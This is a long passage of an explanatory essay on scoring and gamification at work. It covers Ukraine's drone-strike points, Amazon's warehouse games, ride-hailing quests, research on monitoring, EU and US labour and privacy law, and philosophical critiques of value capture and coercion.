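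Officials change the points as the war changes. In September 2025 they doubled the reward for hitting soldiers. Hrytseniuk said Russia had pulled its vehicles back out of reach and was relying on small infantry groups instead. In March 2026 they added extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems, and in April they made an enemy drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. On 4 December the Defence Ministry announced that air defence units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

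The fivefold reward for jet drones can change which targets a crew chooses. Suppose a crew hits 40% of the slower propeller drones it fires at but only 10% of the jets. If both are worth one point, the crew earns 0.4 points per attempt on the slow drones and 0.1 on the jets, so it has little reason to try for a jet. If a jet is worth five points, the crew earns 0.5 per attempt on jets, more than on the slow drones. Pseudo-rewards that satisfy the shaping theorem leave the best plan unchanged, but Ukraine's points are meant to change what units do.

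Laichter reports that by August 2026, units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year, and more than 400 units had received deliveries. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95% of drone units had joined. Fedorov has said that the ministry set up the scheme to get verified data on what its strikes hit, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. That data would be valuable even if the points motivated nobody, since soldiers under attack already have strong reasons to try.

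Officials also point to results at the front, saying that Ukrainian drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026 and that, for five months running, Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. It is hard to know how much the points scheme contributed, because Russia was sending large numbers of infantry into attacks at the time and nearly every drone unit is in the scheme, which leaves no comparison group. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst, told The Washington Post that the casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

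The score may not even measure the right thing. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that Ukraine also needed to coordinate its drone units better and strike deeper behind the front. A count of kills can reward a unit for hitting an easy target rather than covering a neighbouring unit's retreat. The ministry's published rankings also depend partly on where a unit is posted. Points buy drones, so a unit in a busy sector gets more equipment and can then score more, although the army's ordinary supplies reduce this effect.

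One could also object that scoring deaths is immoral in itself. The scheme's defenders could answer that armies have always ranked targets and that the points only make the ranking explicit. But killing a soldier who is surrendering is a crime regardless of the points, so the people who review the videos have to check that a strike was lawful as well as real.

### Setting, checking and correcting the points

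Ukraine's points and the token rankings differ in who controls the score and in what happens when it goes wrong.

| | Claudeonomics and KiroRank | Shopify's dashboard | Ukraine's drone points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the points? | Employees who built a ranking in which more tokens meant a higher place | Engineering managers | The government, which gives each type of target its own value |
| Who checks the results? | Nobody had to before a score counted | The head of engineering talks to the top users | Reviewers, from at least two videos |
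| How do errors get corrected? | The ranking closes | An automatic cut-off within a day, and a change of name | Officials change the values, four times between September 2025 and December 2026 |

A score can go wrong because it gives things the wrong weight or because people fake it. Officials can fix the weights by changing the points, for example by making jets worth more if they are getting through. But raising the value of a target also increases the reward for a false claim, so better weights need better checking as well. The token rankings had neither, and because they measured only one thing, there was little to adjust short of closing them. Newspapers reported the waste before the companies acted.

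Ukraine also finds out unusually quickly and reliably whether it has chosen a good score, because a bad one lets more Russian drones reach their targets. A software company may need a year to learn whether a feature was worth building, if it finds out at all.

### Jobs with scores that are safe to play for

Employers can judge whether a score is safe by asking how much easier it is to raise the score than to do the job. A strike on a vehicle is hard to fake when two cameras record it. A Foldit player can raise the score only by finding a protein shape with lower computed energy. Training quizzes are also fairly safe, as long as people can't look up the answers, because people have to learn what the firm wants them to learn to earn the points.

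Workers in some ordinary jobs could chase the score without neglecting the job if the score were better designed. A sales team could count a sale only after the customer has kept the product for three months, so that pushing people into purchases they regret earns nothing. In warehouse picking, customers notice if they get the wrong item, but the pick rate leaves out the strain on the picker's back, and pickers can use tricks to raise it without moving goods any faster. Scoring accuracy and setting a speed limit would be safer. Claims handling is a poor candidate for scoring until the insurer can trace mistakes to the decisions that caused them.

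Programming is harder to classify. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells an AI coding agent, told a podcast that firms should rank engineers by output instead of tokens. But the industry has tried measuring output in lines of code, and Gergely recalls that programmers could easily inflate the count with code nobody needed. A team could reasonably keep score of repaired bugs if somebody else reported the bugs and wrote the tests. It could not score the choice of what to build that way, because tests do not show whether anyone wanted the feature.

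Employers can't quickly count most of what nursing, teaching and management are meant to achieve. A hospital could count how often nurses turn patients to prevent pressure sores, and compare that count with the number of sores. But if it gave points for comforting frightened patients, the scores would mostly reflect which nurses remembered to tick the box.

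## How much must an employer watch to run the game, and what does the law allow?

People can trust a score only if somebody checks it, as reviewers check the videos of Ukrainian drone strikes. In an ordinary job, the employer's software would check scores by recording what people do, so a firm that wants a better game often has to watch its staff more closely. How closely it has to watch them depends on the kind of game.

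| Game feature | What the software has to record | What the same record can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Live points | Each finished action and its time | Every pause between actions |
| Race between teams | Each team's running total | Little about any one person |
| Individual ranking | Each person's total | Who is slowest |
| Streak | Which shifts or rides each person completed, missed or refused | Illness, holidays and strikes |
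| Personal challenge | Each person's results over weeks or months | How much more the person could do, and for how little money |

The game could discard most of this data immediately. To update a picker's cartoon car, the software needs only a signal that the picker has just scanned an item. But the scan usually goes into a log with the picker's name and the time, and employers have other uses for logs. If the insurance office awards points for each closed file, its log will also show that a handler closed nothing between 2:00 and 2:40 on a Tuesday. Her manager could bring that up at her review, or the payroll software could cut her bonus. The log would not show whether she had spent those 40 minutes on the phone with a widow whose house had flooded.

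### Amazon's warehouse games

Amazon first offered games at one warehouse in late 2017, and by May 2019 it ran them at five, from suburban Seattle to near Manchester in England, as Bensinger (2019) reported in *MissionRacer* for The Washington Post, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns. Robots bring tall shelves to a picker at a workstation, and a light or screen shows which item to take. When the picker scans the item, the scan moves a racing car or a dragon on a small screen. Some games set individuals, teams or whole floors against each other, while in others players build a castle together. Players earn points and virtual badges. By March 2021, Amazon planned to offer up to six games at warehouses in at least 20 US states (ASI Central, 2021). Players could also buy virtual narwhals and dinosaurs, according to Vice's *Amazon is expanding its dystopian games for warehouse workers*.

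Workers who spoke to Bensinger anonymously said the games made the job less tedious. One woman had at times picked nearly 500 items in an hour while playing a car-racing game against other pickers. That is well above the required rate, which employees at several warehouses said Amazon had raised from 100 items an hour to 300, and later to nearly 400. Her best hours don't show how the games affect an average shift, and Amazon has not published a trial of them.

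Amazon told Bensinger that playing was optional, that it did not monitor the results of the games and that it did not penalise people who stayed out. All of that can be true and still not protect workers much, because Amazon records the scans anyway and can dismiss or reassign people who are too slow. Suppose a warehouse warns its ten slowest pickers each month. A picker who averages 300 items an hour has 19 slower colleagues, so she is safe. Then 15 of those colleagues, who average between 280 and 299, start playing and speed up by 10%, to at least 308. Only four colleagues are now slower than she is, so she gets a warning, although she works as fast as before and nobody has looked at a game score.

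A fixed standard would spare her, but only until the employer raised it. The consultant Gabe Zichermann told Bensinger that games can hide rising targets, because firms usually keep their scoring formulas secret. A gold star that took 20 solved customer problems may later take 22 or 25. In 2019 a former Amazon worker, Postyn Smith, said the games gave bonuses that "boost your score for returning from break faster", as quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Gamification is broken*. Such a bonus is more troubling because it extends the game into time that belongs to the worker.

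Amazon's games seem to have added little surveillance, since the scanners were already there, but they gave pickers a reason to like being scanned. A hospital or an insurance office that wanted the same game would have to install monitoring in order to run it.

### Quests and streaks for drivers

Ride-hailing companies have less direct control over their drivers. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU's research agency on working conditions, says that platforms often treat their workers as self-employed and therefore cannot set their hours or give them formal quotas. They rely on incentives instead. A quest pays a bonus for completing a number of rides in a set time, such as the 60 rides in a week that Bensinger mentions. A streak pays a bonus for several rides in a row.

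Platforms hold enough data to set a different target for each driver, and a hypothetical example shows why they would want to. A driver earns $10 a ride after expenses, completes two rides an hour and usually stops after 50 rides a week. The app offers her $90 for reaching 60. The ten extra rides take five hours and earn her $190 including the bonus, or $38 an hour instead of her usual $20. If she stops at 58 rides, she has worked four extra hours at her usual rate and the company pays no bonus.

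Another driver always does 70 rides. The same offer would pay him $90 for rides he would have done anyway, so the company would do better to set his target at 80. Once the first driver has reached 60, the company can raise her target to 65. A good video game also matches its difficulty to the player, for the reasons Csikszentmihalyi gave, but it does so to keep the player absorbed. The company uses the same calculation to find the least it has to pay for extra hours.

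According to Eurofound, a driver who is about to log off may get a message from the app saying that he is a few euros short of a target or a few rides short of a streak. This takes advantage of people's tendency to try harder when they are close to a goal, although it isn't always a trick. At 59 rides, the last ride is worth $100 to the driver in the example, so she has good reason to continue. Another technique, forward dispatch, offers the next ride before the current one has ended and makes the button for continuing the easiest to press. It worked so well that drivers were overworking and burning out, and the company eventually removed it.

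Eurofound concludes that such designs lengthen working hours, but it does not quantify the extra hours or what drivers earn for them. The Lyft driver whose weekly bonuses fell by more than half is one case. The evidence on general working conditions is clearer. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 French delivery workers, most of them self-employed on paper, which found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Simet and Bacciarelli work for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, whose research in a dozen countries also found drivers accepting rides they thought unsafe because a refusal could lower their ratings. A streak that ends when a driver turns down a passenger adds to that pressure.

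### Stress, injury and performance

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it raises stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled 70 samples in 2022 and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance.

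These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. But the average covers many mild kinds of monitoring, and a system that times every scan and can get people fired is probably worse than average. Monitoring by itself doesn't seem to improve performance, so a firm that installs it for a game is relying on the game for the whole benefit, and most of the trials of sales contests and points found little.

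The evidence on injuries is more indirect. The game developer Adrian Hon, quoted in GamesIndustry.biz, cites reporting by the news organisation Reveal that Amazon's warehouses had more than double the US warehousing industry's rate of serious injuries. Long shifts and heavy loads could explain some of that gap, and monitoring can hurt people's backs only by making them work faster. In December 2024, the staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's internal studies had linked the pace of work to injuries, which Amazon disputed. If the link is real, a game that gets a worker to pick 500 items an hour increases her risk of injury even if she enjoys it.

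### The French case against Amazon

The most detailed legal test of warehouse monitoring comes from France. The CNIL, the country's data protection regulator, inspected Amazon's French logistics company in November 2019 and fined it €32 million in December 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million.

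The dispute was mainly about three measurements from the workers' scanners, which PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* describes. The "stow machine gun" alert appears when a worker shelving goods scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart, which may be a sign of a mistake. "Idle time" appears when a scanner is inactive for more than ten minutes. "Latency time" records shorter gaps around breaks and at the start and end of a shift. Supervisors saw idle time as a blue bar on a dashboard, and Amazon argued that they could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

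The regulator had considered all three measurements too intrusive, but the court allowed them. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on European court rulings, reports that the court found they went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their health and safety. The court ruled against Amazon on storage, because it had kept every indicator for each worker for 31 days and used them for several purposes, including planning and appraisal, without showing why each purpose needed a full month of data. Amazon did not contest that it had also failed to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policy.

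The court's reasoning carries over fairly easily to games, though it was not judging one. A French employer could probably run a live race on scanner data, but it could not keep all the data afterwards in case it proved useful. Someone who picks 300 items an hour for 18 ten-hour shifts in a month generates about 54,000 timed scans, while a monthly league table needs only one total for each player. The court also accepted the idle-time alert partly because it ignored pauses of less than ten minutes, so an employer whose game flagged every two-minute pause could not count on the same result. A speed race would also fit poorly with the "stow machine gun" alert, since it would reward the haste the alert is meant to catch.

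### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU has written stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise work through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company can prove otherwise. It also regulates the software that manages them, and most of those rules protect the self-employed too.

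Quests and streaks would remain legal, but a platform would have to tell drivers what its software monitors and which factors matter most in decisions about their pay, so a driver could find out why her target is 60 rides and her neighbour's is 50. The platform could not use automated systems to process data about drivers' emotional or psychological state, or to collect data while they are not working or offering to work. An app therefore could not track drivers on their day off to find the best moment to offer a bonus. Only a human could suspend or dismiss a driver, however low the driver's score. The platform would also have to consult workers' representatives before it changed its systems, which should include changing the rules of the game.

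The directive also forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health. A message telling a tired driver that he is two rides short of a bonus looks like a good test of that rule. The rule covers only people who count as employees, so it can restrict such messages only if drivers have that status.

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, by the news site EUobserver's count (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before the deadline, without Lithuania. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.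 The main provisions of the Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Unions also fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

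The delay matters because a driver generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that her country has not yet turned into law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but that is slow. Existing law still gives drivers some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for automating the suspension of drivers. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. A streak that resets after a sick day would penalise workers in much the same way if the platform gave people with long streaks first choice of shifts.

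The directive does not protect warehouse pickers or office workers whose employers are not platforms. They rely on the GDPR, national labour law and the EU's AI Act instead.

### Emotion and high-risk AI

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It affects game designers directly because a game that aims for flow has to know whether a player is bored or anxious, and a camera or microphone might be a quick way to find out.

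The Commission's non-binding guidelines also apply the ban to systems that infer emotions from typing, posture or movement, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction and amusement but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes. So an employer may use AI to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not that a claims handler has stopped enjoying herself. The employer can still adjust the game's difficulty based on her results, or ask her whether she is enjoying it.

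The Act also treats AI as high-risk when an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate people's performance, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A program that learns from each worker's past to set personal challenges very likely qualifies as AI, though one that only counts scans and moves a car may not. If managers used the learning program's score to evaluate people, the employer would have to tell workers about the system and have competent people oversee it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties to begin, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. An employer who builds such a game now will probably have to meet them while the game is still in use.

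### Warehouse quotas in the United States

American law regulates the pace of work more than the data employers collect about it. California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, has applied to large employers since January 2022, and New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. California's law requires employers to give workers a written description of each quota and of what may happen if they miss it. A quota may not stop workers from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Workers who think a quota has done this can request their own speed data for the last 90 days.

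An optional game mostly falls outside this law, because a target counts as a quota only if missing it can lead to some penalty. The law would cover the pick rate behind the game, and it would also cover game scores if managers began to discipline people for low ones. It is less clear whether the law covers the bonus for hurrying back from a break, which forces nobody to give up a break but rewards people with points for doing so.

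French and Californian law protect workers in almost opposite ways when employers collect the same kind of data. In France, the employer may not keep detailed records longer than it needs them, while in California a worker can use three months of records as evidence against the employer. For a worker with a bad back, deletion can stop a manager from bringing up an old slow week, and access can help her show that the rate was impossible to meet without skipping breaks.

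States have done less about software that makes decisions about workers. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion and dismissal, and has forbidden them to use AI that discriminates. Under such a law, an employer could still use game scores in an appraisal, as long as it gave notice and the scores did not disadvantage a protected group. A speed score might well disadvantage older or disabled workers.

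### Scores and supervisors

Employers can reply that somebody has always judged workers, and that a visible score may be fairer than a supervisor's opinion. In 2000, Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers and found that over half of the variation reflected the raters' habits, not the managers' performance. A picker whose supervisor dislikes her would reasonably prefer a number. She can also see it during the shift, while she can still improve it, instead of waiting for a year-end review.

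This argument is strong when the score measures something workers control, and when they can see the rule and challenge mistakes. In many systems they can't. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The supervisor's opinion often still counts, as when Amazon's managers choose whose gaps between scans to excuse.

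Customers' ratings are weaker still as a defence, because they are opinions that merely look like measurements.

### Scores that only the worker sees

A firm could avoid much of this conflict by not collecting the score. It needs to know that an item has left the shelf, but for most purposes it does not need to know who took it. The scanner could send the item's code to the stock system without the picker's name. It could store her count and history, and use them to work out her points and set her next challenge, without sending any of this to the employer. By Deci's account, a private score is also more likely to motivate her.

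Teams can also race without anyone revealing an individual score. Suppose Ann picks 280 items, Ben 310 and Cleo 340. Each pair of scanners shares a secret random number, which one scanner adds to its count and the other subtracts. Ann's and Ben's scanners share 500, Ann's and Cleo's share 200, and Ben's and Cleo's share 300.

- Ann's scanner reports 280 + 500 + 200 = 980.
- Ben's reports 310 − 500 + 300 = 110.
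- Cleo's reports 340 − 200 − 300 = −160.

The reports add up to 930, the team's true total, because every random number is added once and subtracted once. With much larger random numbers, the employer could learn nothing about a person from their report alone. Cryptographers call this secure aggregation. It needs a reasonably large team, since in a team of two each member can subtract their own score from the total to get the other's.

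A private ranking is a little harder because some system has to compare individuals. That system could show each person her own place, as the leaderboard in the decoding experiment did, and delete the totals that night.

Under these designs, the employer could not pay individual bonuses from the game or trace a wrong item to the person who picked it, unless it kept names for a few days until customers had received their orders. It would also need another way to manage slow workers. The French regulator thought a milder change would be enough for Amazon, which could use real-time data to help workers in difficulty, plus some weekly totals, according to HR Law Canada's *Amazon subsidiary in France fined €32 million for excessive employee surveillance practices*. HRreview's *Amazon fined millions for ‘excessive’ worker surveillance* reports that Amazon defended its system as standard in the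 industry. A firm that already uses scan data to plan shifts and appraise staff has little reason to give it up for a game. If it keeps tracking each picker's rate in another system, hiding the game score from managers makes almost no difference to the picker.

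## Does a gamified job leave workers in charge of their own aims?

If a picker's score stays on her scanner, she doesn't have to worry about how her manager will use it. But she may start working through lunch to beat yesterday's total, and then it matters whether she cares about the total for her own reasons or only because it is on the screen. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah who loves games but distrusts most scores outside them, has spent years on this problem.

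### Goals that players drop

Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, starts from Suits's definition and separates a player's goal, which is what they aim at during the game, from their purpose, which is their reason for playing. In charades the goal is to win, but the purpose is usually to have fun with friends, so a player who wins but makes everyone miserable has failed in their purpose. Some people play because they value winning itself, or the prize money. Others play for the struggle and care about winning only while the game lasts, which Nguyen calls striving play.

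Nguyen argues in *Précis of Games* that people can make themselves want something for an hour. His example is Twister, the party game in which players stretch across coloured spots on a mat. Falling over is the funny part, but only if the player was really trying to stay up. Players who only pretended to care would also have no reason to finish a good game. They could lose on purpose whenever they were about to win, to make the struggle last longer, and they would never become absorbed in it.

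Nguyen thinks this ability to take up a goal and drop it again can enlarge people's agency, their capacity to choose aims and act on them. Chess makes players calculate, and the board game Diplomacy makes them scheme. He compares games to yoga. People who can move however they like tend to repeat the same movements, while strict instructions get them into postures they would never have found. Somebody who has played many games has more ways of acting to choose from, even though other people wrote the rules.

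A work game could in principle do the same. A trainee claims handler who earns points for each unanswered question she finds in a file might learn to read more inquisitively. In a reply to Nguyen, Camp pointed out that people also take up temporary goals outside games, for example when they start knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. If so, staff could treat a work target the same way and care about it only until the end of the workday.

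### When the goal stays

Nguyen worries that people often fail to drop a goal that comes with a score. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two friends of a relative who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their steps. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

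He calls this value capture. It happens when a person has rich or still-developing values, an institution or a device offers a simpler version of them, and the simpler version takes over the person's decisions without any adjustment. He argues that this is harmful.

1. People's lives go better when they can adjust their values in the light of experience.
2. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so individuals cannot adjust them.
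3. In value capture, a person lets such a measure, exactly as it stands, decide what counts as doing well.
4. So people with captured values lose the chance to fit those values to their own lives, even if they agreed to the measure.

The first step comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argued that people try out goals and learn from how it feels to live by them. Nguyen did this as a rock climber. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and he was miserable while trying to climb higher grades. When he began looking instead for elegant routes to climb with control, he came home restored.

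For the second step, Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each the amount of land an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only local people could say how big it was. Acres give less information about what land is worth to a family, but a distant official can use them. When a claims office replaces "settled the claim fairly" with "closed the file", it likewise loses information but gains a measure that outsiders can use.

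Nguyen's definition of value capture excludes people who use a measure as a rough guide, check now and then whether it serves what they really want, and change it if it doesn't. A subtler kind of capture, which Nguyen calls application capture, is probably more common at work. A claims handler may sincerely say that she cares about treating claimants fairly, but look at her file count every evening to find out whether she had a good day.

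Nguyen's best evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among applicants to American law schools. Before *US News & World Report* ranked the schools, applicants had to ask themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most of them seemed to take it for granted that they should get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had a practical reason, since employers read the rankings too. Nguyen's closest example from a workplace is a pastor whose church ranked its clergy by monthly baptisms. The pastor noticed that he was writing more popular sermons and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth.

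Nobody seems to know how many workers in gamified jobs change in this way. Experiments with workplace games have measured output and mood, but not whether workers came to care about different things.

### Why the same clarity helps in games

Climbing grades, like law school rankings, are scores that other people invented. Yet in *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen credits the grades with showing him the pleasure of moving well, because he would never have paid such close attention to his body without a hard route to climb. A ranking of journals had the opposite effect on his work as a philosopher. He had entered the field to ask large questions about morality and beauty, but he spent years writing narrow technical articles because the top journals favored them, and he nearly quit.

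Nguyen gives several reasons for the difference between games and gamified work. 99% Invisible's *The Score* summarises his view that people can quit a game without consequence but get fired if they give up on their performance targets. Players also have thousands of games to choose from. Another reason is that a game's points usually buy nothing outside it. In Science Friday's *We’re All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen said that this lets players take wild risks, whereas workers have to be careful because their points are tied to things they need.

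The reason most relevant to gamified jobs is how the score is chosen. Nguyen quotes the board game designer Reiner Knizia, who called the scoring system his most important tool because it determines what players want. Knizia can pick any goal that makes the next hour interesting, whereas an employer picks one it can measure across thousands of people. Presenting that goal as a car race doesn't make it suit the worker any better.

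The freedom to leave explains less about value capture than Nguyen sometimes implies. Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026) reports that he frames value capture as losing the ability to opt out. But the philosophy rankings were a pair of websites with no official authority, and nobody made the two friends buy Fitbits. They could have stopped at any time, but the scores still replaced their own aims. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, complains that Nguyen often conflates games with other scoring systems, and some of his cases do blur the distinction. A listener told Science Friday that he recorded hikes with his dog in a spreadsheet, aiming for 300 miles in a year. That is a metric and hardly a game, but Nguyen called it the ideal story because the man used the score to get more of a life he wanted.

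Being able to revise a score, as well as leave it, seems to protect people. Nguyen now has his students design their grading system together, and he valued their argument about what grades are for even more than the system it produced. A dozen claims handlers could do something similar with their points, but a company with hundreds of thousands of pickers could not, even if it let all of them vote. Nguyen met this limit in a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. In his slightly fictionalised account, the campaign settled on 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to ask for creative work, but nobody could have tracked it from year to year.

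Nguyen has also changed his mind about what is wrong with value capture. In the talk abstract *Value Capture* (2021), he said that people who internalise metrics damage their own autonomy. By 2024 he was least sure of this version of the argument. Everyone gets values from parents, friends and colleagues, so values cannot be bad just because they come from outside, and many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to overcome their laziness. He now argues only that captured values are likely to fit people badly. This claim is easier to defend, but an employer can answer it by showing that a particular score suits a particular worker.

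### Doing the right thing for points

Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks workers can lose something even when the score fits the job perfectly. The central claim of a paper he published in 2026 is that "actions remain right in outcome but become defective in moral quality," as quoted in Miller's *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*, the university's account of the paper.

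Suppose an adviser on a pharmacy help desk warns a customer about a dangerous combination of drugs. On Kim's view, the warning has its full moral worth only if the adviser gives it for the customer's sake. Badges and rankings draw the adviser's attention to the reward instead. If this effect lasts, the adviser still does the right thing but exercises less moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons.

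The premise about motives is old. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same fair price because it is good for business, and who therefore gets no credit for honesty. People who judge actions by their results reject this, since the customer is served equally well whatever the motive. But they still have a reason to care about motives. If the help desk awards a badge for finishing calls within six minutes and a confused caller needs twenty, an adviser who works for badges will cut the call short.

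The premise that games change motives is a factual claim, and Kim's examples are weak evidence for it. One employee of Omnicare, a pharmacy company whose help desk used a game called OmniQuest, looked forward every night to seeing new badges. That shows enthusiasm, but the employee may have cared about callers just as much as before. Kim also cites former US Air Force drone operators, who said their missions were like playing a video game. They may have been describing the screens and the distance from their targets, which would feel the same without any points.

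One objection is that wages already give workers a selfish reason to do good, yet nobody thinks less of a nurse's kindness to a patient because she is paid. Kim could answer that a salary gives the nurse a reason to take the job and turn up, but not to comfort this patient now, whereas a point for each comforted patient would give her a reason to do so. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to commissions and piece rates, which also reward single acts, usually with something more tempting than a badge. Anyone who accepts the argument should worry about an estate agent's commission at least as much as about OmniQuest.

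Kim also fears a slower harm to whole professions, in which metrics replace reasons. A claims handler who refuses a claim should be able to explain why to a colleague. If "I was four files behind" becomes a normal answer, new staff will not learn what a good refusal looks like. This concern is more serious than how much moral credit someone deserves for a single phone call, though the harm would take years to appear and the examples don't test for it.

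Kim's earlier work was more cautious about general verdicts. In *Ethical issues in gamification* (2016), Kim and Kevin Werbach accused critics of painting "with too broad a brush" and proposed judging each scheme in its context, by whether it exploits, manipulates or harms people, or damages their character.

### Games that people cannot refuse

An adviser who dislikes badges may be able to ignore them. Adrian Hon, a game developer who has criticised Amazon's warehouse games, thinks that choice matters a great deal. He told Science Friday that gamification is coercive "where you have no choice but to play the game". People choose to use the exercise app Strava or the language app Duolingo and can stop whenever they like, whereas Uber drivers have to accept the games that come with the work. Hon calls the voluntary kind generic, and it may be harmless.

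He argues that games are valuable partly because players are free to refuse them. Workers who need their jobs cannot refuse an employer's game, so he concludes that such a game uses the appeal of play without the freedom that justifies it.

One job can contain things a worker can refuse and things she cannot. The publisher's summary of Hon's *You've Been Played* describes warehouse workers who win an award if they beat their colleagues in a dragon race and "can be fired" if they don't. By Amazon's account, the race at its warehouses is optional, and workers are fired over their pick rate. So the coercion comes mainly from the rate. The race makes things worse if it raises the rate for everyone or leads workers to see the threat of being fired as a contest.

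A voluntary game can also become coercive without any change to its design. Someone who counts steps for fun is in a different position once an insurer or an employer wants the count. In *If You Can't Win, Cheat* (2020), Hon asks whether people should feel bad about cheating in such cases. He admits that he cheats at his Apple Watch, which used to keep prompting him to stand up during the four-and-a-half-hour train journey from Edinburgh to London. Nobody made him wear it, so cheating is not a reliable sign of coercion. But when the score is compulsory, a picker who opens a menu screen so that she can go to the bathroom unrecorded is protecting her own aim against her employer's, which is some evidence that the rate has not captured her values.

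Drivers resist in similar ways. *Beyond Riding* (2025), a paper about ride-hailing, says that games imposed by managers may motivate drivers at first but take away their "sense of consent" and their power to set limits on their work. Cheon and Erickson contrast these with games that workers start themselves, in which, according to Burawoy, workers exercise agency even as they help the firm. The basketball experiment is consistent with this, since the salespeople who did not embrace the game felt worse.

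### Informing a worker and getting around her

Manipulation interferes with a person's judgement, whereas coercion can leave it intact. A driver who accepts an unsafe ride because he might lose his account is coerced, but he understands his situation.

A design informs a worker when it gives her true information that she can weigh against her other reasons, and it bypasses her judgement when it influences her in some other way. One test is whether it would still work if she understood how it worked and had time to think. A message that the next ride completes a quest and earns $100 passes this test, because it would also persuade a careful person. Suppose instead that an app tells a driver not to lose her 40-day streak, and the streak earns no money. The past 40 days don't make tomorrow's shift worth more to her. If she would have stayed at home after a minute's thought, the message worked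 because she acted before thinking it through. Rewards that decay when players stay away tend to fail this test for the same reason.

Many people blame secrecy. The American Marketing Association's *Gamification Is Manipulative. Is It Ethical?* quotes the view that gamification is completely unethical when it has a hidden agenda. It also mentions Kim's proposal to give players more time to think about why an action is worth doing.

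But openness is not enough, as Disney's hotel laundries show. Everybody there could see the scoreboard, which workers nicknamed the "electronic whip". Nguyen recounts in *Games* that productivity soared, but workers also suffered more injuries and began to skip bathroom breaks. They found the game's goals hard to ignore even while they resented caring about them. Fear probably played a part, since the board named slow workers, and to that extent it was ordinary coercion. But as far as the workers' own description is accurate, they knew exactly what the board was doing to them and could not stop it. The second check is therefore whether a worker who disagrees with the score can act on her own view.

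### Work that workers endorse, and work that was dull already

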